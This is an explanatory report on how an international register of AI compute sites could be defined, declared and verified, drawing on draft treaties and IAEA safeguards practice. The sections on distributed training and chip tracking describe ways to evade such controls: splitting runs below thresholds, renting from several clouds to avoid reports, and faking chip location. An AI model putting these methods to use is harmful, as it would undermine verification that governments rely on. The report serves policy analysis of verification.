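# Declaring the Locations of AI Systems to an International Authority: How a Register Would Work and What It Would Have to Verify

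## What is proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

A register of AI sites would be a record, held by an international body, of where states keep the computers used to build and run advanced artificial intelligence. A site is a bounded place, with its buildings, that a state can declare and inspectors can visit. Each state would submit declarations, which are formal statements of what it has and where. The international body, called the authority here, would compile the declarations into the register, add updates as they came in and organize checks. No international obligation to declare AI sites appears to be in force. There are a small number of proposals, written by people who think governments may one day want to limit AI together and who doubt that rivals would trust each other to do so without checks.

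A state that accepts such a limit must show the others where its relevant computers are and satisfy them that it has no more elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors call the first requirement correctness, meaning that what a state has declared is true, and the second completeness, meaning that it has declared everything it was obliged to declare. If a government declares ten data centers, inspectors can visit all ten, count the machines, read the power meters and be fairly sure that the ten entries are right, but they may still have no idea whether there is an eleventh.

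Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem in a similar way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. Verifiers must check that a state's declared uses of AI computing comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires them to account for everything that known data centers do and to rule out hidden ones. These tasks correspond only loosely to correctness and completeness, because the paper is about declared *uses* and a register is about declared *places*. A building's entry in the register can be correct in every detail even if the building houses an undeclared project.

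The paper's main proposal is six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance fairly soon, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

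### Models, chips and the two units

The AI systems at issue are models, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights using large amounts of text, images or other data, so no programmer has to set them by hand. Training the most capable models takes months. The finished weights are stored as a file. Running the model, which specialists call inference, means using the weights to answer a question or perform a task. A company can serve millions of people at once by running copies of the same file.

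Both activities require an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers do on AI chips, processors designed for this work or well suited to it. A cluster is a set of AI chips, in one place or networked together, that can work on one task. A data center is the building or campus that houses the chips, including its power supply and cooling. It may hold several clusters, as well as ordinary servers not used for AI. A cluster may also span more than one data center if the links between them are fast enough, so the number of data centers may differ from the number of clusters. The same chips can train a model one month and run it the next, so an inspector cannot tell from a cluster's location what its owner does with it.

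Two units recur in the proposals. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computation a training run used. An H100-equivalent is a unit of capacity, equal to one H100, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. The first unit is like the distance a car has traveled and the second is like the power of its engine. To get from one to the other you need the time:

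time = total FLOP ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × FLOP per second that each one achieves)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. If a large run gets 40% of that, a reasonable round figure, 1,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second.

The table applies this to some amounts that matter later. The two treaty thresholds and the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The figures for OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4 come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which also describes 10^26 FLOP as the level that had by then become standard for extra regulatory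 scrutiny. The times are rough calculations from the assumptions above.

| Amount of computation | FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 2 × 10^21 | about 80 minutes |
| MIRI draft: approval and monitoring begin | 10^22 | about 7 hours |
| MIRI draft: training prohibited above this | 10^24 | about 29 days |
| Training DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | about 4 months |
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | about 19 months |
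| Common regulatory threshold in 2024 | 10^26 | about 8 years |

A register of sites records computing capacity, whereas a limit on training restricts the total computation used. The number of chips at a site therefore gives only an upper bound on the computation that could have been done there in a given time. A state with a modest cluster can cross any of these thresholds if it runs the cluster for long enough.

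### What a register could be for

How much a register would have to contain depends on what it is for, and the published proposals want quite different things from it.

The least demanding aim of a register is to give warning of large training runs. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense and strategy, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers, and an undeclared or unmonitored run above that level would be a breach. Neither side would have to stop building anything. The authority would need to know in advance how large a run will be and which chips it will use, and it would need an inventory of chips to compare the declarations with.

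The article concedes that an agreement to give warning is weaker than a cap on capability. Even this agreement would work only if both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither believes that a small lead will become a lasting monopoly. Having to scramble to respond to a surprise must also hurt a state more than hiding its own run would help it. A leading state that thinks its lead might prove decisive has little reason to sign, though the state behind it would be glad to. The article assumes that terms acceptable to both sides exist but does not try to show that they do. It treats the deal as bilateral for simplicity, but a working version would need the cooperation of the other countries that host chips and cloud services.

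Enforcing a limit on training takes more than knowing that a run is planned. Verifiers have to establish that the run stayed under the ceiling, so they need to know how many chips the operator used, how it connected them, how heavily it used them and for what. A limit can also concern something other than size. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test future models for how much they help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing them widely. Whatever the rule, verifiers have to identify which models, data and code the operator really used, so that they can test the right ones. This work starts from a list of addresses. The scheme Baker and colleagues propose covers only activity on thousands of AI chips over several months, so it excludes small users.

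Controlling chip transfers requires a different kind of record. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonize and monitor national rules on advanced AI. He also sketches a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with rules certified by the agency could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a unique identifier for every such chip, recorded in a registry, then add a chain of custody and random audits. The registry would track chips from owner to owner and would need little information about what anyone computes. Belfield thinks this is practical because many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the whole scheme depends on the assumption that progress in AI will continue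 to require ever larger amounts of computing.

Recent experience with American export controls suggests that a register tracking only hardware would have a gap, because companies can rent computing in another country without importing chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from rented data centers abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued new rules aimed at both routes. A register of serial numbers might catch smuggling, but it would also need to record who the customers are to catch renting. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way of confirming the location of exported advanced chips, according to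 HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險*. That would be a national measure, with no declaration to an international body.

The most demanding proposal, from Scher and colleagues, is for the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that could get around those limits. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents of AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

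That last provision makes completeness much harder, because it covers chips that companies bought years ago. Scher and colleagues argue that the authority can't register only new chips, even if new production soon dwarfs the old stock, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total. They also reject a voluntary register, because each of the two powers would assume the other was hiding something. Given their aim, this seems right. A warning agreement could still work if it missed a small cluster, which is unlikely to produce a strategic surprise quickly. A halt at 10^24 FLOP leaves far less room for omissions, because 1,000 hidden chips could reach the ceiling in a month.

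MIRI writes that the political will for its plan does not exist, and it lists the plan's drawbacks, including the risk that verification leaks sensitive information and the loss of the American lead in AI. It suggests that governments approach the plan in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A partial register would fit among these first measures, even for governments that do not intend to go further.

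### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The closest thing to a forum for discussing such a register is a dialogue between the United States and China. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said the first session took place in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ even on the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

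It is unclear whether that exchange happened. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gave the date as 27 November and seems to be the only report that names a day. Neither a meeting nor a postponement appears to have been publicly known at the start of December.

Accounts of the agenda do not mention disclosing sites or training runs, though the delegations may have raised them in private. Before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also suggested later talks on AI agents that escape control and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The incident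 channel is closest to a declaration, but it would carry alerts after something had gone wrong, whereas a register is a standing record. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would pass on.

The understanding about AI reached at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November shows how far off verification is. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor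 compliance.

Another obstacle to an international authority is that the US and Chinese governments disagree about international bodies. Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that China's Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December.

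## What would have to be declared: systems, chips or data centers

A treaty could require states to declare the locations of AI systems in use, copies of model weights, chips, clusters or data centers. Systems and weights are software, which has no fixed location, so most proposals would have states declare where hardware is, even when the concern is software.

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the company running it routes the question to one of its machines with spare capacity. Those machines may be in several countries, and the company can start copies of the model or shut them down as demand changes. An accurate statement of the system's location would have to list the machines running it, and that list may be out of date within an hour.

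A copy of the weights has a location, but anyone with access can make another. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models, which anyone may download, at about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, because they spread the model over many chips and save versions as they go. Barnett concludes that a state might be unable to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. An inspector could confirm that a declared copy exists (correctness) but not that there are no others (completeness).

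A chip can only be in one place at a time. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues favor rules that attach to chips because chips are physical and so easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. A cluster is harder to define because its operator can enlarge it or break it up by changing the network. A data center doesn't move, but its boundaries can be unclear. Epoch AI, a research organization that maps large AI data centers, counts buildings within roughly 10 km of each other as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

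Locating hardware is a much better way to track the training of AI models than their use. Barnett writes that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train one of the most capable models, but only a few to run it. A register of large clusters can therefore show where a state could train a new model of that kind, but not everywhere that people are running an existing one.

### Six hard cases

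The table shows what an honest declaration would include in some awkward cases, depending on which of the five things states had to declare under a treaty.

| Case | System in use | Copy of weights | Chip | Cluster | Data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model served from ten countries | One system, many places | Ten copies or more, often changing | Yes | Yes, if large | Yes |
| Foreign company renting chips in a host state | Host may not know | Host may not know | Yes, but not the tenant's work | Yes, but not the tenant's work | Yes, but not the tenant's work |
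| Weights copied to an undeclared machine | No | No | Only if the state tracks every chip | No, if small | No |
| Training run split across sites | Nothing in use yet | A copy or part at each site | Yes, but not the link | Not if the state counts each part separately | Yes, but not the link |
| Classified data center with few AI chips | Secret | Secret | Yes | Only above a size limit | Yes, with everything else there |
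| AI on phones or vehicles | Millions of places | Millions of copies | Too many to list | No | No |

If a company served a model from ten countries, a hardware register would list at least ten buildings without showing that they run the same model. Such a register is enough for a limit on training, but an agreement to withdraw a particular model would also require the company to report where it runs that model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in the earlier MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this monitoring difficult because it has to cover every running copy. They suggest keeping the weights inside a few closely watched data centers from the start, though they expect that security that could stop the most capable states could take many years to develop. Once somebody has copied the weights to an undeclared machine, only a register of individual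 chips has much chance of including that machine.

When hardware is rented, one party owns it and another uses it. Epoch AI lists a 473-megawatt site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, as the fifth-largest known AI data center by the power its computers can draw. If a foreign company rented chips there, Malaysia could declare the building and its contents correctly without knowing what the tenant was doing. The location of the chips doesn't settle the legal question of which government should answer for the tenant.

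If a treaty covered every data center above 5 megawatts, a government would have to declare the one that runs its classified networks, even if it held no AI chips. The other side would then learn a secret of no use to the treaty. A rule about chips avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with a military site that holds a great many of them. Barnett thinks states may not be willing to include such sites, and Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments keep AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities.

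No version of the register works for phones and vehicles. A minimum size would exclude them, which is reasonable for an agreement on training, since Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice anyone who pooled consumer hardware on a large scale. Excluding them would not be adequate for a treaty on AI-enabled weapons. Harack and colleagues describe mobile devices in sensitive uses, especially weapons, as extremely hard to verify.

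### The covered chip cluster

The most precise definition of a declarable unit comes from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who call it a covered chip cluster. In the original version it is any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, if the chips meet at least one of three conditions:

- they are in the same place
- the machines that hold them can exchange more than 25 gigabits of data per second in total
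- they work together over a network.

The limit is low. Two standard servers with eight H100s each hold exactly 16 chips and fall outside the definition, but adding a third server in the same building would bring all 24 chips under it. A single GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized Nvidia server, exceeds the limit. Because the definition is based on capacity, it also covers chips from Google, Huawei and others, and nobody has to decide exactly which powerful processors count as AI chips.

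Covered clusters would have to be in declared facilities. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they were, as long as their owners didn't combine them, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because it fits their two limits on training. They assume that operators use 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that roughly doubles an H100's speed, and get 50% of the chip's theoretical maximum. They call this realistic but optimistic. Each H100 then performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, and 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16:

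10^22 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 per second) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 per second) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Under these assumptions, a violator could train about two and a half times as fast as under the round figures used earlier for 1,000 H100-equivalents. An undeclared cluster at the limit could reach the draft's approval threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. The register would therefore do little to enforce the approval rule against owners of small clusters. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

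They also wanted a number that ordinary people wouldn't exceed by accident and that governments had some hope of enforcing. They think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100, so a cluster of 16 chips is smaller than those they are confident of finding.

The limit concerns training, not use. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, more than the roughly one terabyte that Barnett gives for the leading open models, so an undeclared cluster could probably run one. Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model, if anyone built one, could run on hardware below the limit.

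### Splitting a training run between small clusters

The two-year figure assumes that one cluster works alone. If a hundred clusters of 16 H100s worked together without any loss of efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 7.3 days, and none of them would be large enough to require declaration by itself.

The definition covers the hundred small clusters as a group, since they work together over a network. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that a ban still has to be enforced. If inspectors found one of the clusters, its owner could deny doing anything prohibited. How serious this problem is depends on how much efficiency the operator loses by splitting the work.

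In ordinary training, each chip calculates how the weights should change, and the system averages these changes before the next step begins. Exchanging results after every step requires very fast connections. Low-communication methods reduce the traffic. In the best-known family, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then exchange and average the total changes in their weights, and continue from the result. If they do this every hundred steps, they communicate about a hundredth as often, but the copies diverge between exchanges, which makes the average less useful.

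The method works well across a few sites. Researchers at Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, using the version of DiLoCo in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the result matched training in a single data center on standard language benchmarks. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, well below the 25 in MIRI's definition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a system for training models above 100 billion weights over slow connections, with losses it describes as negligible.

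Training across four regions is very different from training across a hundred small clusters. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that the results showing no loss of quality covered at most eight copies of a model. Researchers had also mostly measured how well the models predicted text, and had done little to test how well they performed tasks after further training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled larger networks and found that training efficiency falls steeply as the number of small clusters grows.

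So the experiments are stronger evidence against a high size limit than against a low one. If a treaty covered only data centers with more than 10,000 chips, a state could split a run among a few sites just below that size, which is close to what researchers have already done. Getting around a limit of 16 chips would take many more sites and waste much more computing, but the waste would have to be enormous to make the run impractical. If the hundred clusters lost half their efficiency, they would need about two weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP, and if they lost 90%, 73 days. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that a government could still afford a run that cost 30% more because the operator had split it.

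MIRI changed its definition in April 2026 to make such splitting harder. A set of chips now also counts as a covered cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the total for 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an owner could keep a group of them under the limit on computing speed and still train a fairly large model. MIRI estimates that the new condition nearly doubles the cost of secretly training one of the most capable models and forces the operator to use five times as many clusters. These figures suggest that cheating would become more expensive and that more people would be in a position to report it, which falls short of MIRI's claim that the change closes the loophole.

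A developer could also split a run without owning any hidden hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer rents from several cloud companies and keeps each rental below the level that triggers a report. The term comes from dividing bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Even if the register listed every data center involved, with an accurate count of its chips, the authority would still not know about the run. The cloud companies could look for signs of a split run in the traffic between their customers' machines, but this would be difficult unless they shared information with each other.

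Legitimate companies also have reasons to improve techniques for training across multiple sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that developers could build smaller data centers wherever the grid has spare capacity and run them as one cluster. If that becomes common, heavy traffic between sites will be routine, and an authority will find it harder to treat it as suspicious.

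*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller as the strongest skeptic. He regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing and thinks governments could control it only by controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. The experiments so far don't support so strong a conclusion, since they involved small numbers of sites and specialized chips. Harack and colleagues more usefully start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split runs with very little loss, and they conclude that any rules would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

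### Tracking chips or declaring buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that an authority should concentrate on tracking chips rather than finding data centers. Their first premise is that small sites matter and the authority can't count on finding them. Because of distributed training, they worry about groups of as few as 5,000 chips. Such a group needs about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide it.

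Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* disagrees. It argues that money, scarce sites and chip shortages make secret construction unlikely, and that even if developers split their training across sites, each site would be too big to hide. But it describes a government supervising companies, whereas Scher and Thiergart worry about a government that hides the sites itself. The two also agree more than it first appears, because Transformer's remedy starts with tracking the big technology companies' chip purchases.

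The second premise is that a rule about data centers covers too much. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the power used by data centers went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen because companies have since built many AI sites, but the point still holds for ordinary corporate and government facilities. Inspectors there would only be looking for AI chips, so the treaty might as well be about the chips.

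Their third premise, which Belfield shares, is that the supply chain is narrow enough for an authority to follow each chip from the factory. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed to produce AI chips. The premise is convincing for chips that don't exist yet, but much weaker for those that companies have already sold, which Barnett agrees are considerably harder to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Factory records wouldn't show the authority who has those chips now.

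The argument supports counting chips, but it doesn't justify leaving buildings out of the register. A chip register needs a way to confirm where each chip is. In principle, a chip could respond to servers in known places, which would use the delay to estimate its distance. But that requires new or modified hardware, and anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Inspectors can already visit a building, count its chips and install cameras, but they need its address. Registering sites would also quickly cover most existing chips because, as Barnett notes, relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Scher and Thiergart favor monitoring both chips and data centers, with more weight on chips when the parties distrust each other.

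The covered chip cluster already combines declaring chips with declaring data centers. The number and speed of the chips determine whether a state has to declare the facility that houses them. A building without AI chips stays out of the register, and inspectors have a specific site to visit. This looks like the best available option, provided that the authority also tracks new chips from the factory.

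### A low limit or a high one

A high limit would keep the register short. Epoch AI's catalog of large AI data centers has 96 sites, whose computers can draw a total of 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly 70,000 times MIRI's limit. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers of all kinds with more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 8,000 H100s each. Companies have built many more since, but a register that started at 10,000 H100-equivalents would probably still have hundreds of entries rather than tens of thousands. Most of the owners would be large companies, which could keep their chips where they are.

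A limit of 16 would bring in universities, startups and ordinary businesses. There seems to be no published count of such clusters. Scher and colleagues assume that most chips are at a few sites and that the remaining sites have very few each. If so, lowering the limit would add many entries to the register but little computing power. It would also impose more on each owner, because owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into monitored buildings and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this is too onerous, because people already rent cloud computing in the same way.

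A high limit could let large amounts of computing just below it go undeclared. The table uses the same assumptions about speed as before and adds the dates by which Scher and colleagues would want clusters of each size monitored.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date after the agreement starts |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | about 28 hours | day 1 |
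| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

At 10,000 and below, the dates closely follow the times, so an owner who began a prohibited run on the first day would come under monitoring about when the run reached the ceiling, or shortly before. The schedule doesn't quite fit the draft's main text, which gives states 120 days to locate and register every covered cluster. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a gradual start gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

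An agreement with a higher ceiling could use a proportionally higher limit. If the authority accepts that an undeclared cluster could reach the ceiling in two years, the limit is 16 H100-equivalents for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, about 1,600 for 10^26 and about 16,000 for 10^27. An agreement that only gives warning of very large runs could therefore work from the short list, at least until developers learn to split runs efficiently between sites below the limit.

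A critic could reasonably call 16 H100s far too strict a limit, since a cluster that size would need about 40 years to match the training of GPT-4, which has not caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues want a margin because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of about threefold improvement a year, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. At a threefold rate, in three years 16 H100s could do in 27 days what takes them two years today. The draft would restrict research to slow these improvements and would let the authority lower the limit, perhaps to 8. Barnett writes that governing AI through its hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

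## How nuclear declarations work, and what they have missed

States have declared nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for more than fifty years, so the nuclear record is the best available evidence of how a register of AI sites might perform. IAEA inspectors check that states do not use civilian nuclear programs to make weapons, work that the agency calls safeguards.

Two documents set out most of what a state must tell the agency. Almost every state that has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, based on a model text from the early 1970s (INFCIRC/153). Most also have an Additional Protocol, which is optional and based on a 1997 model (INFCIRC/540). The agreement mainly concerns nuclear material, and the protocol adds much more about places and activities, which makes it closer to a register of AI sites.

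### Accounts of nuclear material

Under the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153), a state's basic undertaking is to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its own territory and anywhere else under its control.

The state must submit an initial report listing this material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also supplies design information for each facility: its location, purpose, capacity and layout, how material moves through it, and how the operator measures that material. Inspectors then compare the building with the documents. The IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs, and a state that considers a design particularly sensitive can ask inspectors to examine the documents on the state's own premises.

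After that, the system works like bookkeeping. Operators measure what enters and leaves each part of a plant and take stock at intervals. The state reports the results, and inspectors check them using their own measurements, cameras and seals. The central calculation is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and measures 508 kg at the end. It should have 510 kg, so 2 kg is unaccounted for. The plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so a gap of 2 kg is not alarming by itself. Large plants are harder to judge. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and the operator can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, about ten times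 the amount needed for a bomb.

Checking a state's nuclear material against its declared accounts mainly tests whether the declaration is correct. It reveals a secret program only if the program took material from the declared stock, leaving a shortfall. If a state mines its own uranium and enriches it in a secret plant, its declared accounts can still balance perfectly. On routine inspections, IAEA inspectors may go only to agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA can request a special inspection elsewhere if it considers a state's information inadequate, but it needs the state's agreement to get in. It seems to have demanded one against a state's wishes only once, in North Korea.

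### When a state must declare a new plant

INFCIRC/153 requires states to send the agency design information before nuclear material arrives at a new facility, but leaves the exact deadline to more detailed rules that the agency agrees with each state. One of these, Code 3.1, originally set the deadline at 180 days before the material arrived. A state could therefore spend years building an enrichment plant without telling the agency and still comply.

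In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq described below, the IAEA's board changed the rule. Under modified Code 3.1, a state must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build it or authorizes construction. The change gave inspectors more time and also made it a violation to have an undeclared plant under construction. Under the original rule, a satellite photograph of a half-built plant was not evidence of a violation, because the state could still declare the plant later.

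Iran accepted the modified code in 2003, the last state with significant nuclear activities to do so. An opposition group had revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz the year before, while Iran was still building it. In 2007 Iran announced that it was going back to the original version. Two years later it told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, a few days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly. Iran argued that it had declared the plant in time, because its parliament had never ratified the modified code and no material had yet reached the plant. The IAEA answered that a state cannot change these arrangements on its own. The agency has the better legal argument, since Iran's safeguards agreement allows changes only by mutual consent, but it still did not get the information.

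Iran stopped applying the modified code again in 2021, and the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board still called on it to resume. By then the agency was also asking Iran for new design information about plants it had declared long before, because military attacks in June 2025 had damaged them (IAEA, 2025).

An AI treaty would need a similar rule for when a state must declare a data center. It could require the declaration when the state approves the plans, when construction begins, when the chips arrive or when the operator switches them on. MIRI's definition of a covered chip cluster resembles the original Code 3.1 because it refers to a set of chips, so an empty hall with power and cooling for 50,000 chips would not count until the chips arrived.

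### What the Additional Protocol adds

Under the protocol, states must describe many things that contain no nuclear material. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

The most useful part for a designer of an AI register is the definition of a site. The state draws the site's boundary in the design information for each facility. The site must include adjacent installations that provide or use essential services, such as waste stores and the shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material, as well as nearby buildings where companies make certain sensitive equipment. A state therefore can't leave out a workshop that serves the reactor, although it can argue that a neighboring building has nothing to do with the reactor. The IAEA may ask about places outside the boundary that appear connected to the site,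 and the state must make every reasonable effort to answer.

Article 2 lists what the state has to declare, and Article 3 gives the deadlines. The table covers the main items.

| Subject | What the state provides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Every building on a nuclear site | Its use, its contents if the use doesn't make them obvious, and a map of the site | 180 days after the protocol takes effect, then every 15 May |
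| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, if the state funds, authorizes or controls it | General description and location | Same |
| Manufacture of sensitive equipment, such as centrifuge parts | Location and scale of the work | Same |
| Uranium mines and ore-processing plants | Location, operating status and capacity | Same |
| Development of the fuel cycle over the next ten years | General plans, once the authorities have approved them | Same |
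| Exports of listed equipment | Identity, quantity, destination and date | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |

States must describe every building because material accounts cover only the places where a state says it keeps material. With a complete map, inspectors can compare each building's declared use with satellite images and pick out those that don't seem to match. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives states a standard format so that their entries can be compared.

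Each annual update covers the previous calendar year, so a state that finishes a building on 1 January 2026 has until 15 May 2027 to add it to the map. That delay is acceptable for uranium mines but would be far too long for AI, because on the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach MIRI's prohibited level of training in 12 days.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", meaning access beyond routine inspections. According to the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2020), they may use it to check for undeclared material and activities, to resolve an inconsistency or to confirm that a state has shut a facility down. The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a site can ask to see any other building there with 2 hours' notice. Once inside, they can look around, take samples and measure radiation.

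These rights are limited. The agency may not use them to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". If it has a question about a state's declaration, it must usually give the state a chance to explain before requesting access. It can choose any location in the country for environmental sampling, also with at least 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress. But a state that can't provide access may offer samples from an adjacent place or satisfy the agency in some other way.

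Inspectors use complementary access sparingly. They used it 183 times in 2018, in about 6% of 3,011 field verifications, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

### The system in numbers

In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News's summary of the agency's annual statement. That is an average of about two verifications per location. The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), which puts the number of states at 191.

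Of the 190 states, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 138 of those also had an Additional Protocol. For 75 of the 138, the IAEA concluded that *all* nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For the other 63, it drew this conclusion only about *declared* material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for 32 states without a protocol. The IAEA therefore vouched for the completeness of declarations in about 41% of the states with comprehensive agreements.

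That does not mean it suspected the rest. Many have little or no nuclear industry, and the evaluation takes a long time. This suggests that an AI authority could confirm that the declared sites are in order years before it could rule out undeclared ones, even if the states concerned cooperated.

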